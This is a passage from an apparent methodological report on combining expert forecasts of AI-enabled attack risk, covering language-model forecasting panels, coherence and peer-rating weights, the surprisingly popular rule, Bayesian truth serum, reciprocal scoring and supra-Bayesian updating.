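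They applied the conditions to their panels of language models, using three published tests of how well AI agents attack and defend software. They hid one agent's success rate and asked a panel to estimate it from the other agents' results. Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. The estimates were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents' results.

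In the second condition, Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names of the agents and the tests, and the correlation fell from above 0.9 to below zero on two of the three tests. Telling the panels which agents they were judging restored most of the improvement, and describing the tests added little. The panels were evidently using what they knew about the agents, not just patterns in the numbers.

The panels were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as calibrated. Cooke's calibration score is designed to detect this fault, so a panel could pass the looser standard and still do badly on the stricter one. On one test, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. Danger thresholds raise the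 same problem, because they concern models more capable than any before them.

Passing also didn't resolve large disagreements. Both models passed with nearly equal accuracy, but their panels' estimates of the number of criminal actors with the most capable AI were 27 and 175. Accuracy in estimating success rates on software tests evidently doesn't show which panel to believe on such a different question.

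A human panel could be tested on the same two conditions, and Parry and colleagues have in effect run part of the second test. All their groups gave higher estimates of outbreak risk when asked to imagine that novices with models were more successful. The estimates moved in the right direction, but no one knows how much they should have risen. People may also react less to a result than they predict they will. The median expert on an earlier panel had put the annual risk at 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team. Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters after a model had done so, and the median estimate was still only 0.3%. This is not a clean test, because the respondents and the wording differed.

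The analyst could ask each of the five invented experts for two answers, one assuming that 25% of novices succeeded with a model's help and one assuming that none did. Suppose E answers 10% both times. If E had cited laboratory uplift as the main reason for concern, the answers contradict that reason, and the analyst should ask E to explain or revise them. If E had cited the number of people who would try, the answers are consistent with that reason, and the analyst needs evidence about attackers instead.

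## Can coherence, self-rated expertise or peer ratings identify the better experts?

Without seed questions, which have known answers, an analyst can still look for signs of skill in whether an expert's answers fit together, how experts rate themselves and one another, and how closely they agree. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, point out that "expert" can mean someone whose judgment gets extra weight because of qualifications and experience, or someone who makes especially accurate forecasts. A substitute for seed questions has to identify the second kind of expert without checking any forecasts against outcomes. Rae and Alexander also argue that all expertise is weakest where there is little relevant history and nobody understands the causes well, as is largely the case with AI-enabled attacks.

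### Answers that do not add up

A set of probabilities is *coherent* if it obeys the rules of probability. Suppose an expert considers the first mass-casualty attack of next year and gives a 2% chance that it happens with AI help, 1% that it happens without AI help, and 5% that it happens at all. Any such attack would either involve AI help or not, so the third figure should be the sum of the first two, 3%. An analyst can tell that at least one of the three figures is wrong without waiting to see whether an attack happens.

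The usual correction replaces the expert's answers with the coherent set that has the smallest sum of squared changes. Here it spreads the gap of 2 percentage points equally over the three answers, giving 2.67%, 1.67% and 4.33%. The distance d between the original and corrected answers is the square root of that sum, about 0.0115. The analyst can then convert d into a weight such as e^(−βd), where a larger β penalises incoherence more. This expert gets 89% of the weight of a perfectly coherent one if β is 10, and 32% if β is 100.

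*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves that for any incoherent forecast there is a coherent one that scores better however events turn out. In the example, the correction lowers the total squared error by 0.00013 whether or not an attack happens. But the guarantee covers only the total score for the three answers. If no attack happens, raising the first answer from 2% to 2.67% makes that answer less accurate, and the danger threshold depends on that answer.

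Squared distance also works badly for rare events. Suppose A gives a 0.01% chance to an attack with AI help, 1% to an attack without it and 2% to an attack of either kind. The correction raises A's first answer to 0.34%, 34 times the original. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, start by requiring that a measure of incoherence be zero for coherent answers and positive for all others. Many measures meet this requirement. One of them, relative entropy, changes small probabilities by ratios and would raise A's first answer to only about 0.014%.

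The weights have the same flaw. Suppose all five experts make the same proportional mistake as the expert in the first example. Each gives their usual figure for an attack with AI help, half that figure for an attack without it and two and a half times that figure for either. E's distance is then a thousand times A's, only because E's numbers are larger. With equal weights, the linear pool of the corrected answers is 3.0%. With β at 100, E gets about 0.1% of the weight and the pool is 0.38%, so a rule meant to detect careless reasoning nearly excludes the most worried expert for a mistake that all five made.

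### What coherence has gained

In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues found the coherent set of probabilities closest to all of a panel's answers taken together, giving everyone equal weight. They used five existing collections of forecasts, from 160 people in all, about share prices, economic indicators, two basketball games, and house prices and pollution in Houston. Each person judged 34 events, most of them combinations such as one event happening and another not.

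The method beat the plain average on all five collections. Its largest gain was on share prices, where the average scored 0.286 and the corrected pool scored 0.245 (lower is better). Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so the average did worse than that and the corrected pool did barely better. If every expert is coherent and answers every question, the method gives the same result as the plain average.

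Coherence can still help if some experts skip questions, as *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* explains. For example, a virologist could judge the laboratory steps of an attack but give no estimate of how many people would attempt one.

Later work added weights to the correction. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* used both on nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election, from some 16,000 people, and found that this was significantly more accurate than correction alone. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* also combined correction and weights, in two studies. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues reanalysed that paper's data, in which 58 students judged general-knowledge statements, along with data from 2,858 people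 who worked out probabilities about the genes of two invented turtle species. They corrected everyone's answers before applying weights, so their gains come from the weights alone.

Fifty British intelligence analysts took a similar test. They used statistics about four tribes to estimate the probability that a detained man belonged to each one. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they averaged 154% in one group of analysts and 177% in the other, which had just learned a standard technique for weighing hypotheses. Correcting this in each analyst's answers reduced the average error by 35%, and then averaging all fifty corrected sets brought the total reduction to 61%. Giving the more coherent analysts more weight in that average made it slightly less accurate.

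| Test | Questions | Error compared with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predd and colleagues, correction only | Shares, economy, basketball, housing | 3% to 14% lower |
| *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, correction and weights | General knowledge | up to 30% lower |
| Collins and colleagues, weights only | General knowledge | up to 21% lower |
| Collins and colleagues, weights only | Turtle genes | up to 38% lower |
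| British analysts, weights only | Tribes | slightly higher |

The rows use different measures of error, so they can be compared only roughly. The "up to 21%" figure is the best result among 1,800 combinations of weighting rule, coherence score and group size, and nobody could have picked that combination without the answers. It also comes from a group of 100 that Collins and colleagues built by drawing repeatedly from about thirty students.

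None of these questions resembles an AI-enabled attack. The closest are from two experiments in which undergraduates forecast terrorism. Their probabilities for attacks by al-Qaeda and attacks by others added up to 2.4 times their probability for terrorism as a whole. This is a good reason to check the answers of a panel on AI danger for coherence, but it doesn't show that more coherent forecasters were more accurate.

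### Why a coherent expert may know nothing

Collins and colleagues think coherence goes with accuracy for two reasons. In the turtle task, applying the rules of probability correctly gave the right answer, so coherence and accuracy were nearly the same skill. In the general-knowledge task, coherence came from knowing the answers. Someone who knows that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon will give that statement 100%, the same claim about Buzz Aldrin 0%, and "one or the other" 100%, without thinking about probability. Weighting by coherence worked better when dozens of other questions separated the related ones, because people who were guessing then forgot their earlier answers.

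Neither reason applies well to attacks. The rules of probability don't determine how many people would try to release a virus. Nobody remembers the answer either, so an expert who stays consistent across widely spaced questions may just have a good memory or a habit of checking the arithmetic. Superforecasters do better than other forecasters on coherence tests, so coherence weights would probably favour them. Because superforecasters tend to expect less change than domain experts, the weights might lower the pooled risk estimate, and the analyst would have no evidence that the lower estimate was more accurate.

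An expert can also be coherent and wrong. Four people in the turtle experiments answered 50% to everything, which satisfied every rule, so weighting strongly by coherence gave them great influence. Larger groups did slightly worse under this weighting because they were more likely to include one of the four. Someone certain that Aldrin was first on the moon would be just as coherent as someone who knew the truth. Similarly, an expert on a panel about rare attacks could get full weight by answering zero to every question, because the zeros add up correctly.

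Coherence on one topic is a weak guide to accuracy on another. When Collins and colleagues weighted the students by their coherence on the other 59 topics, the gains were small and unreliable, and almost vanished when related questions came one after another. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* likewise found that weights helped more on the items used to calculate them than on unrelated items. In the same experiment, correcting the answers improved accuracy every time. Analysts of AI danger have a decent reason to ask experts related questions and send contradictions back to them, but much less reason to weight the experts by their coherence.

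### Reputation and self-assessment

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) is the best direct test of status. It reports on six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts in fields such as biosecurity, public health and weed ecology. After introducing themselves, participants privately rated from 0 to 10 how well they and everyone else would do on test questions. They then answered five to ten factual questions from their field, to which the organisers knew the answers.

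Participants agreed closely about who the experts were, with a correlation of 0.85 between self-ratings and the average rating from peers. The correlation was high even where most participants were strangers who had heard one another speak for about a minute. Peer ratings mostly rose with years of experience but hardly predicted accuracy. Across the six workshops, the correlations between peer ratings and accuracy ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 before discussion and from −0.12 to 0.47 after it, and none was statistically significant.

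Reputation may carry some information about experts' accuracy, but far too little to justify giving one expert several times the weight of another. Averaged over Burgman and colleagues' workshops, with larger ones counting for more, the correlation between reputation and accuracy is about 0.19 before discussion and 0.18 after. If that is the true strength, the better-regarded of two experts would be the more accurate one about 56% of the time. Burgman and colleagues' conclusion that status cannot identify the accurate people, and that only testing can, is therefore a little too strong. Each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, so a correlation had to exceed roughly 0.4 to 0.55 to count as significant. After discussion, the group's average was about as accurate as its best-regarded member, or more accurate, in every workshop except one, where that member was slightly ahead.

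*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a study of 76 people in natural resource management, found no clear difference in accuracy, calibration or informativeness by age, title, type of employer or previous experience of giving expert advice on the Great Barrier Reef. The 54 who had published at least one report or paper did seem better calibrated than the 22 who had not. This might support requiring panel members to have published something, but it doesn't support ranking them by their publications.

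Self-ratings are harder to judge because Burgman and colleagues don't report how well these ratings predicted accuracy. Their correlation of 0.85 with peer ratings doesn't answer the question, because self-ratings could still have a correlation with accuracy of up to 0.53 even if peer ratings had none. People might know of gaps in their own knowledge that their peers can't see.

Self-ratings are most plausible as a guide to expertise on single questions, and some Delphi panels ask members to rate their expertise on each one. A virologist who knows the laboratory steps can then claim little expertise on terrorist recruitment, whereas one overall rating would count equally for both. Collins and colleagues cite an experiment in which letting people choose which questions to answer improved the pooled accuracy. But choosing among questions with known answers is easier than judging whether one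 understands future attackers. People who have never had feedback on such forecasts have little to base a self-rating on.

Using self-ratings as weights also makes the result depend on how modest each expert is. Suppose A, B, C and D each rate their expertise at 5 out of 10. If E writes 10, E gets a third of the weight and the linear pool is 3.6%. If E writes 1, the pool is 0.81%, below the threshold. Most people in the workshops rated themselves a little lower than their peers rated them. Senior people did so less, so self-rating weights would give them slightly more weight for a reason unrelated to accuracy.

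### Trust and agreement as weights

A method that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974 can turn peer ratings into weights. Each expert divides 100% of their trust among the panel, keeping some for themselves, and replaces their estimate with the average of the panel's estimates, weighted by that trust. They repeat this until everyone has the same figure. The result is a linear pool in which an expert's weight depends on who trusts them and how much those people are trusted.

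Suppose A, B, C and D each give E 5% of their trust and divide the rest equally among the four of them, while E keeps some trust and divides the rest equally among the other four. If E keeps 20%, E's final weight is 5.9% and the panel settles on 0.92%. If E keeps 60%, E's final weight rises to 11.1% and the panel settles on 1.42%, so E's self-rating alone has moved the panel across the threshold. The analyst can prevent this by ignoring experts' ratings of themselves.

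Mendler-Dünner, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Test-time collective prediction*, used DeGroot's formula to combine machine-learning models and proved that the weights approach the best possible ones if the models' errors are independent and unbiased. Their proof requires each model's owner to test the other models on data with known answers. Experts on AI-enabled attacks have no such data, so their trust in one another would rest largely on reputation.

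Similarity weighting gives more weight to people who agree more often with others, so it needs no ratings. Kurvers and colleagues (2019) studied it for yes-or-no decisions such as cancer diagnoses, and found that people who agreed more often with others tended to be more accurate. Suppose judges make independent errors and the typical judge is right 70% of the time. A judge who is right 80% of the time will agree with a typical colleague in 62% of cases, and one who is right 60% of the time will agree in 54%. But if the typical judge is right 40% of the time, the 80% judge agrees in 44% of cases and the 60% judge in 48%, so the method favors the worse judge. It also fails if judges agree because they rely on the same sources.

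Agreement among experts could reveal skill over a long series of decisions, but a panel on AI danger may produce only a few numbers. One simple rule weights each expert in inverse proportion to their average distance from the other four. If distance is measured in probabilities, E gets 6.8% of the weight and the linear pool is 1.0%, almost exactly at the threshold. If distance is measured in log-odds, E gets 14% and the pool is 1.7%. In both cases E loses weight for disagreeing, and would lose just as much after finding decisive evidence that the others had missed. Methods in which experts predict one another's answers are designed to avoid penalizing a well-informed minority in this way.

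### Experts with something at stake

Many people who know most about AI dangers work for AI developers, governments or groups that campaign on the subject. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* lists how to handle strategic or biased experts as an open question in the theory of pooling. Seed scores have some protection against strategy and bias because the true answers don't depend on anyone on the panel, but coherence, self-ratings and peer ratings have less.

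Experts can make their answers coherent with simple arithmetic, whatever result they want. A developer's employee who wants a low result can answer 0.002%, 0.001% and 0.003%, and a campaigner who wants a high one can answer 20%, 10% and 30%. Both sets are coherent because the first two answers add up to the third. Spacing the questions apart makes this harder only for experts who don't write down their earlier answers.

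Peer ratings can be biased by bloc voting and by whether raters agree with the person they are rating. Burgman and colleagues collected ratings before participants had seen each other's answers, which stops people from marking down a colleague for a particular estimate. But prominent AI experts have often stated their views publicly for years, so a rating of an expert's expertise may mostly reflect whether the rater shares that expert's opinion. If so, weighting by these ratings would count the majority's view twice. Leaving out ratings between people with the same employer would deal with bloc voting but not with the bias toward shared opinions.

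Similarity weights give an organisation extra influence for sending more people. Suppose a developer adds three employees to the panel who all answer 0.01%, as A does. With equal weights, the linear pool falls from 2.28% to 1.43%, still above the threshold. With similarity weights based on distances between probabilities, it falls from 1.0% to 0.41%, because the newcomers add their own low estimates and also raise A's weight and lower E's. An analyst who uses any of these weights should at least recompute the pool without each employer's experts in turn, to check whether one organisation can move it across the threshold.

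## What can be learned from experts' predictions of each other's answers?

Experts who know something their colleagues don't are often aware of it, so they expect to be outvoted. Weighting experts by how similar their answers are to the rest of the panel's penalizes them for disagreeing. Their disagreement can be made useful by asking each expert for both an answer and a forecast of how the rest of the panel will answer.

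### When an answer is more popular than expected

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed the *surprisingly popular rule*, which picks the answer that gets more support than the panel predicted. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because it is a large and famous city, and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said no, presumably because they knew the capital is Harrisburg, expected to be in the minority. Since both groups predicted many yes votes, "yes" got less support than predicted and "no" got more, so the rule picked "no".

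Suppose 30% of a panel say an AI model is dangerous, and its members predicted, on average, that 15% would. "Dangerous" got twice the predicted support and "not dangerous" got less than predicted (70% instead of 85%), so the rule picks "dangerous", although a majority vote would pick "not dangerous".

To see why this might be right, suppose everyone knows that 30% of experts would find evidence of danger if the model were dangerous, and 5% would find misleading evidence if it were not. Every expert starts out thinking there is a one-in-three chance that the model is dangerous. Experts who find evidence raise that to 75% and say "dangerous". They expect 23.8% of the panel to do the same (75% of 30% plus 25% of 5%). Experts who don't find any evidence lower their probability from one in three to 27%, and expect 11.7% of the panel to say "dangerous".

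| | Model is dangerous | Model is not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say "dangerous" | 30% | 5% |
| Share the panel expects | 15% | 12% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | "Dangerous" | "Not dangerous" |

Nobody is certain which column is true, so every prediction falls between 5% and 30%. The actual share is at one end of that range, and the correct answer's share is always higher than the average prediction of it. Prelec and colleagues prove this for any yes-or-no question on which ideal reasoners start with the same beliefs. They also prove that votes and stated confidence alone cannot identify the correct answer, because any pattern of the two could arise whichever answer was correct.

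The proof assumes an unlimited number of experts. With 20 experts in this example, the rule would be wrong about 4% of the time if the model were dangerous and 8% if it were not. With five experts, those error rates would be 17% and 23%.

### Paying for honest answers

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) uses the same two questions to reward honesty. An expert who gives answer k scores

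ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α × Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ).

Here x̄ⱼ is the share of the panel that gave answer j, ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of the panel's predictions of that share, yⱼ is the expert's own prediction, and α is a positive number that sets how much predictions count. The first term rewards answers that are more common than the panel predicted. In the example, if everyone predicted that 15% would answer "dangerous" and 30% did, the first term is ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69 for "dangerous" and ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19 for "not dangerous". The second term is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

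Experts can expect to score best by answering honestly. They reasonably treat their own opinion as a sign that others share it, so they expect their true answer to be more common than the panel predicts. This holds in a large panel if the others are also honest and all share the same starting beliefs. The score does not depend on whether the answer is correct, so an honest expert who is wrong can still score well.

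### Minorities that overestimate their support

The surprisingly popular rule relies on people who hold a correct minority view knowing that they are in the minority. Suppose six experts on a panel of 20 correctly say "dangerous", but they mostly talk to like-minded colleagues and expect 60% of the panel to agree. The other 14 expect 20% to say "dangerous". The average prediction is 32%, slightly more than the actual 30%, so the rule picks "not dangerous".

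People project their own views onto others. McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, cite an experiment in which researchers asked students to wear a sign saying "Repent" around campus. Those willing to wear it predicted that 61% of other students would, and those unwilling predicted 30%. Some projection is rational, and the rule allows for it, but too much keeps the rule from detecting a well-informed minority.

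Experts can also manipulate the result. If two of the six who said "dangerous" had predicted 0% instead of 60%, the average prediction would have been 26% and "dangerous" would have won. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with the truth serum, which gives an unlimited penalty to any expert who predicts 0% for an answer that someone gives.

A surprisingly large minority may also be wrong. If 30% of the panel had seen a flawed test result that the others didn't know about, the rule would choose "dangerous" based on bad evidence. Prelec and colleagues accept that the rule can only find the answer that best fits the available evidence.

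For AI dangers, the assumption that experts start with the same beliefs may be the weakest. Experts disagree about how many people would attempt an attack partly because they think differently about attackers, not only because they have seen different evidence. If there are more pessimists than their colleagues realise, the rule will favour the pessimists' answer even if they know nothing that the optimists don't.

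### State capitals, skin lesions and art prices

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, and it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted nearly even splits, which gave the rule little information to use. The capital questions always named the state's most populous city, a tempting wrong answer. The organisers also chose the general-knowledge questions so that the majority would be wrong about half the time. Majorities may do better on questions not selected this way, which would leave fewer errors for the rule to correct.

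The results on art prices are more relevant to rare dangers. Art professionals judged whether modern works cost more than $30,000. For a work priced at $100,000, the average professional had about a 30% chance of saying yes, but a majority said yes only about 10% of the time. Everyone knew that expensive works are rare, and voting counted that shared knowledge once per person. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for "expensive" from 50% to about 25%. A panel whose members all know that attacks are rare could have the same bias against "dangerous". But the artworks had actual prices and the professionals knew the market, while nobody has experience of AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks.

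McCoy and Prelec extended the method to give a probability for each answer. Their statistical model treats each expert as a somewhat error-prone version of the ideal reasoner above. It uses the votes and predictions to estimate the experts' shared starting beliefs, how common each kind of evidence would be if each answer were true, and how likely each answer is. On the same 490 items, it made 27% fewer errors than majority voting. Where people had also stated their confidence, it made 20% fewer errors than the linear pool. It was about as accurate as the surprisingly popular rule at picking answers, but had better Brier scores because its probabilities could reflect uncertainty. For a danger panel, its output would be the probability that "dangerous" is the correct verdict, not the annual chance of an attack.

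If the same people answer many questions, the model can also estimate their expertise without an answer key. These estimates correlated at 0.79 with the 220 participants' accuracy. A rival model that used only votes and treated the consensus as correct reached 0.74, so asking people to predict others' answers may add little to estimates of expertise. Both figures come from quizzes of 50 to 90 similar questions.

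### Pivoting away from shared evidence

When experts give numbers instead of verdicts, their predictions can show how much of the average comes from evidence they all share. Palley and Soll published a method for this, *pivoting*, in 2019. Suppose each estimate gives weight w to private evidence, which is right on average, and the remaining weight to public evidence, s. In a large panel, the average estimate is

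x̄ = (1 − w)s + wT,

where T is the true value. Experts know that public evidence affects everyone's estimates, but their own estimate is their best guide to other people's private evidence. Their average prediction of the panel's average is therefore

z̄ = (1 − w)s + wx̄.

Subtracting gives x̄ − z̄ = w(T − x̄), so the truth lies beyond the average, on the side away from the prediction. The analyst doesn't know w, but it cannot be more than 1, so the cautious version adds the gap only once:

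pivoted estimate = x̄ + (x̄ − z̄) = 2x̄ − z̄.

Suppose public evidence suggests that 5% of graduates could complete a laboratory task with a model's help, the truth is 15%, and experts give public and private evidence equal weight. The experts' average estimate is 10%, their average prediction of each other's estimates is 7.5%, and the pivoted estimate is 12.5%. Pivoting uses the experts' answers to determine which way to adjust the average, so it doesn't need the assumed base rate that extremizing does.

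The direction of the adjustment can still depend on how the analyst words the question. Suppose the five invented experts predict a panel average of 0.9%. If they mean the arithmetic mean, the actual figure of 2.28% is higher than expected, and pivoting raises it to 3.7%. If they mean the geometric mean, the log pool of 0.32% is lower than expected, and pivoting in log-odds lowers it to 0.11%. On the ordinary scale, a predicted average of 5% would even make the pivoted probability negative, which is impossible.

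Other methods use these predictions to set each expert's weight. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020) give more weight to experts whose own probability is far from what they expect others to say, on the theory that such people have unusual information. If all five invented experts expected an average of 0.5%, E would get 86% of the weight and the linear pool would be 8.6%. If the distances were measured in log-odds, A would get 40% of the weight and E 31%, and the pool would be 3.3%. Palley and Satopää (2023) base the weights on how well the experts' predictions match the panel's actual average. E could therefore gain weight under the first method for expecting to disagree with the panel, but lose weight under the second if E misjudged the panel's average.

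### Paying forecasters to match another team

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, reward forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts on questions that may never have a known answer. They divide forecasters with strong records into two teams and pay each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. They reason that the best way to predict what skilled people will say is to work out the truth.

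Experts who are rewarded for matching each other's answers can do so without careful work. In one example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and earn a prize only if their answers agree. They would earn the same prize whether they all did serious modelling and said 500 million or all did nothing and said zero. The lazy solution fails if everyone knows that at least one person will always do the work, and believes that careful work leads everyone to the same answer. But careful experts have reached very different answers about AI dangers.

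In a randomised test, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities a few weeks ahead, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. The organisers offered one group prizes for matching superforecasters and another group prizes for accuracy. A control group had no incentive to be accurate. These are the median errors, on a scale where zero is the control group's mean and lower is better:

| Group | Best estimates | Whole ranges |
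|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid to match superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Paid for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Paying people to match superforecasters produced best estimates about as good as paying them for accuracy did, but slightly worse ranges. The superforecasters were themselves competing for accuracy prizes, so the test doesn't show what happens when both teams are only trying to match each other, as they would be on a question with no known answer.

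A second study did use two such teams. In August 2020, about two dozen proven forecasters estimated American COVID-19 deaths with and without 13 policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but deaths in both 2020 and 2021 were much higher than the forecasters expected. Their median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, and the country reported nearly 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 and gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, a figure the country had passed by the end of September.

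Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported answers that differed from their true beliefs, by about 15% on average. All seven had used their own team's median to predict the other team's, even where they might have thought it wrong.

Private information is a greater problem for AI dangers. Karger, Monrad and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters have an incentive to ignore anything they know that the other team doesn't. They recommend teams large enough that someone on the other side will probably know it too. Larger teams won't help with classified intelligence or a developer's unpublished tests. If E had such evidence but expected the other team's median to be 0.3%, E would earn the most by answering 0.3%.

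### Good at predicting the panel, or just typical of it?

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for judgments of existential risk, and the 2022 persuasion tournament used a version of it. Participants could earn bonuses for giving persuasive reasons and accurately predicting one another's forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

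This may mean that skilled forecasters see less danger, or that people with typical views can predict the group by assuming that others think as they do. Suppose each of the five invented experts predicts that the panel's median will equal their own estimate. C is exactly right, A and B are off by less than 0.3 percentage points, D by 0.7 and E by 9.7. The experts with low estimates look better at predicting others only because most of the panel's estimates are low. An analyst who weighted the panel by these scores would mainly reduce E's influence because E's estimate is unusual.

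### A share of votes reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel showed how easily people confuse a prediction about a panel with a prediction about the world. Experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and predicted what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best match in 2030. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the experts had predicted a share of votes rather than a probability. Yarrow Bouchard objected to this in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), comparing the question to asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. The answer will be close to 0% or 100%, however likely an eruption is now.

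The forum writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how far an expert's predictions about a panel can differ from the expert's own probability. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel's most common answer will be "rapid" with probability 90% if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. The expert should then give a 36% chance that "rapid" will be the most common answer. If the expert is instead predicting the share of panellists who choose "rapid", and that share would be 90% if progress is rapid and 20% otherwise, the best prediction is 36% when scored by squared error but 20% when scored by absolute error.

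By December 2025 the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction can't show which question the respondents were answering, and at least one superforecaster admitted answering the simpler one. The institute's researchers defended the format because it lets them score the forecasts in 2030 even if people still disagree about how fast AI has progressed. titotal suggests also asking for each expert's own probability. A panel on AI danger could likewise ask each expert how likely an attack is and, separately, what the other experts will say.

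## How can a decision maker treat expert opinions as evidence?

A decision maker can treat each expert's probability as data, rather than as a candidate answer to be blended with the others by a pooling rule. A doctor treats a test result this way, asking how often the test comes back positive in sick people and how often in healthy ones. A regulator can likewise ask how likely Expert E would be to say 10% if an attack were coming, and how likely if it were not.

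Treating expert opinions as evidence is called the *supra-Bayesian* approach. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) traces it to work by Robert Winkler in 1968 and Peter Morris in the 1970s. Morris's *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (1974) offered the first theory of using experts that was fully consistent with the view of probability as personal belief. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) explains that Morris compared consulting an expert to running an experiment. The expert sees their probability as a summary of what they know, but the decision maker sees it as new information whose value depends on the expert.

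Bayes' rule then gives

new odds = prior odds × (chance the expert would say this if there will be an attack) / (chance the expert would say this if there won't).

The two chances on the right are called *likelihoods*, and they make up the decision maker's model of the expert. Suppose a regulator starts with a 0.1% chance of an attack this year, and thinks E would say 10% in three out of ten years with an attack and one out of ten years without. Hearing E say 10% triples the regulator's odds, which raises the chance to 0.3%, still far below E's figure. If E would say 10% every year, the ratio of the likelihoods is 1 and the regulator learns nothing from the answer.

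### Five noisy readings of one number

With several experts and a continuous scale, the usual choice is a normal model on log-odds. Suppose the annual chance of an attack has a true log-odds θ. Before hearing the panel, the decision maker's beliefs about θ follow a bell curve with mean m and variance s². Expert i reports

xᵢ = θ + bᵢ + eᵢ,

where bᵢ is the expert's bias and eᵢ is a random error with mean zero and variance σᵢ². If the errors are independent of one another, Bayes' rule multiplies the bell curves together:

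exp[−(θ − m)² / 2s²] × the product over all experts of exp[−(xᵢ − bᵢ − θ)² / 2σᵢ²].

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, and a sum of quadratics in θ is another quadratic, so the result is also a bell curve. Collecting the θ² terms gives its variance v, and collecting the θ terms gives its mean M:

1/v = 1/s² + Σ 1/σᵢ²

M = v × [m/s² + Σ (xᵢ − bᵢ)/σᵢ²].

So M is a weighted average of the prior and the bias-corrected reports, and whoever has the smaller variance gets the larger weight.

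For the running panel, let the prior centre on 0.1% (log-odds −6.91) with a standard deviation of 2, which puts 90% of the belief between 0.004% and 2.6%. Let each expert be unbiased with an error of 2.5, so that a typical expert is out by a factor of about twelve. The prior then contributes 1/4 = 0.25 to the sum of inverse variances and each expert contributes 1/6.25 = 0.16, for a total of 1.05. The five log-odds add up to −28.72, so

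M = (0.25 × −6.91 + 0.16 × −28.72) / 1.05 = −6.02,

with a standard deviation of 0.98. The median of this distribution is a probability of 0.24%, and the 90% range is 0.05% to 1.2%. Each expert has 15% of the weight and the prior has 24%.

The mean probability is 0.39%, well above the median of 0.24%, because a bell curve in log-odds becomes lopsided when converted to probabilities, with a longer tail on the high side. For example, if the true chance is equally likely to be a third of the median (0.08%) or three times the median (0.72%), the average is 0.40%. As with the log pool, the mean is the figure to use for expected harm.

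The panel's estimates also raise the decision maker's median but lower the mean. Before hearing anyone, the decision maker had a median of 0.1% and a mean of 0.64%, which was higher because the wide prior allowed for some very high values. The mean falls because the experts' estimates make those values less believable. The decision maker's probability that the true chance exceeds the 1% threshold also falls, from 12% to 7%.

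This approach assumes that a one-off event has a true log-odds, θ, which each expert estimates with some error. But an attack will either happen next year or not, and nobody will ever observe a "true" probability of 0.24%. The assumption is defensible if θ stands for what someone would believe after seeing all the evidence that exists today. It is harder to defend if experts disagree about how to interpret that evidence, because there may then be no single number for them to estimate.

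### Two experts at 70% can support 84%

The measurement model always gives an answer between the prior and the reports, but the right answer is sometimes outside that range. Suppose two experts start at 50%, each finds separate evidence, and each ends at 70%. Each expert's odds have risen from 1 to 7/3, so each one's evidence is 7/3 times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Someone with both pieces of evidence should multiply the ratios, which gives odds of 49/9, or 84%. The linear pool, the log pool and the median all give 70%.

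Easwaran and colleagues turn this into a general rule, which they call Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". (A credence is a degree of belief.) If two people's probabilities are p and q, both should move to

pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)],

which is the same as multiplying their odds. They found the formula in an 1857 article by George Boole. In their example, adapted from the philosopher David Christensen, a doctor is 97% sure of a drug dose and learns that an equally good colleague is 96% sure. Averaging would make the doctor slightly less confident, though the colleague has just confirmed the dose. Multiplying the odds takes both doctors to 99.8%.

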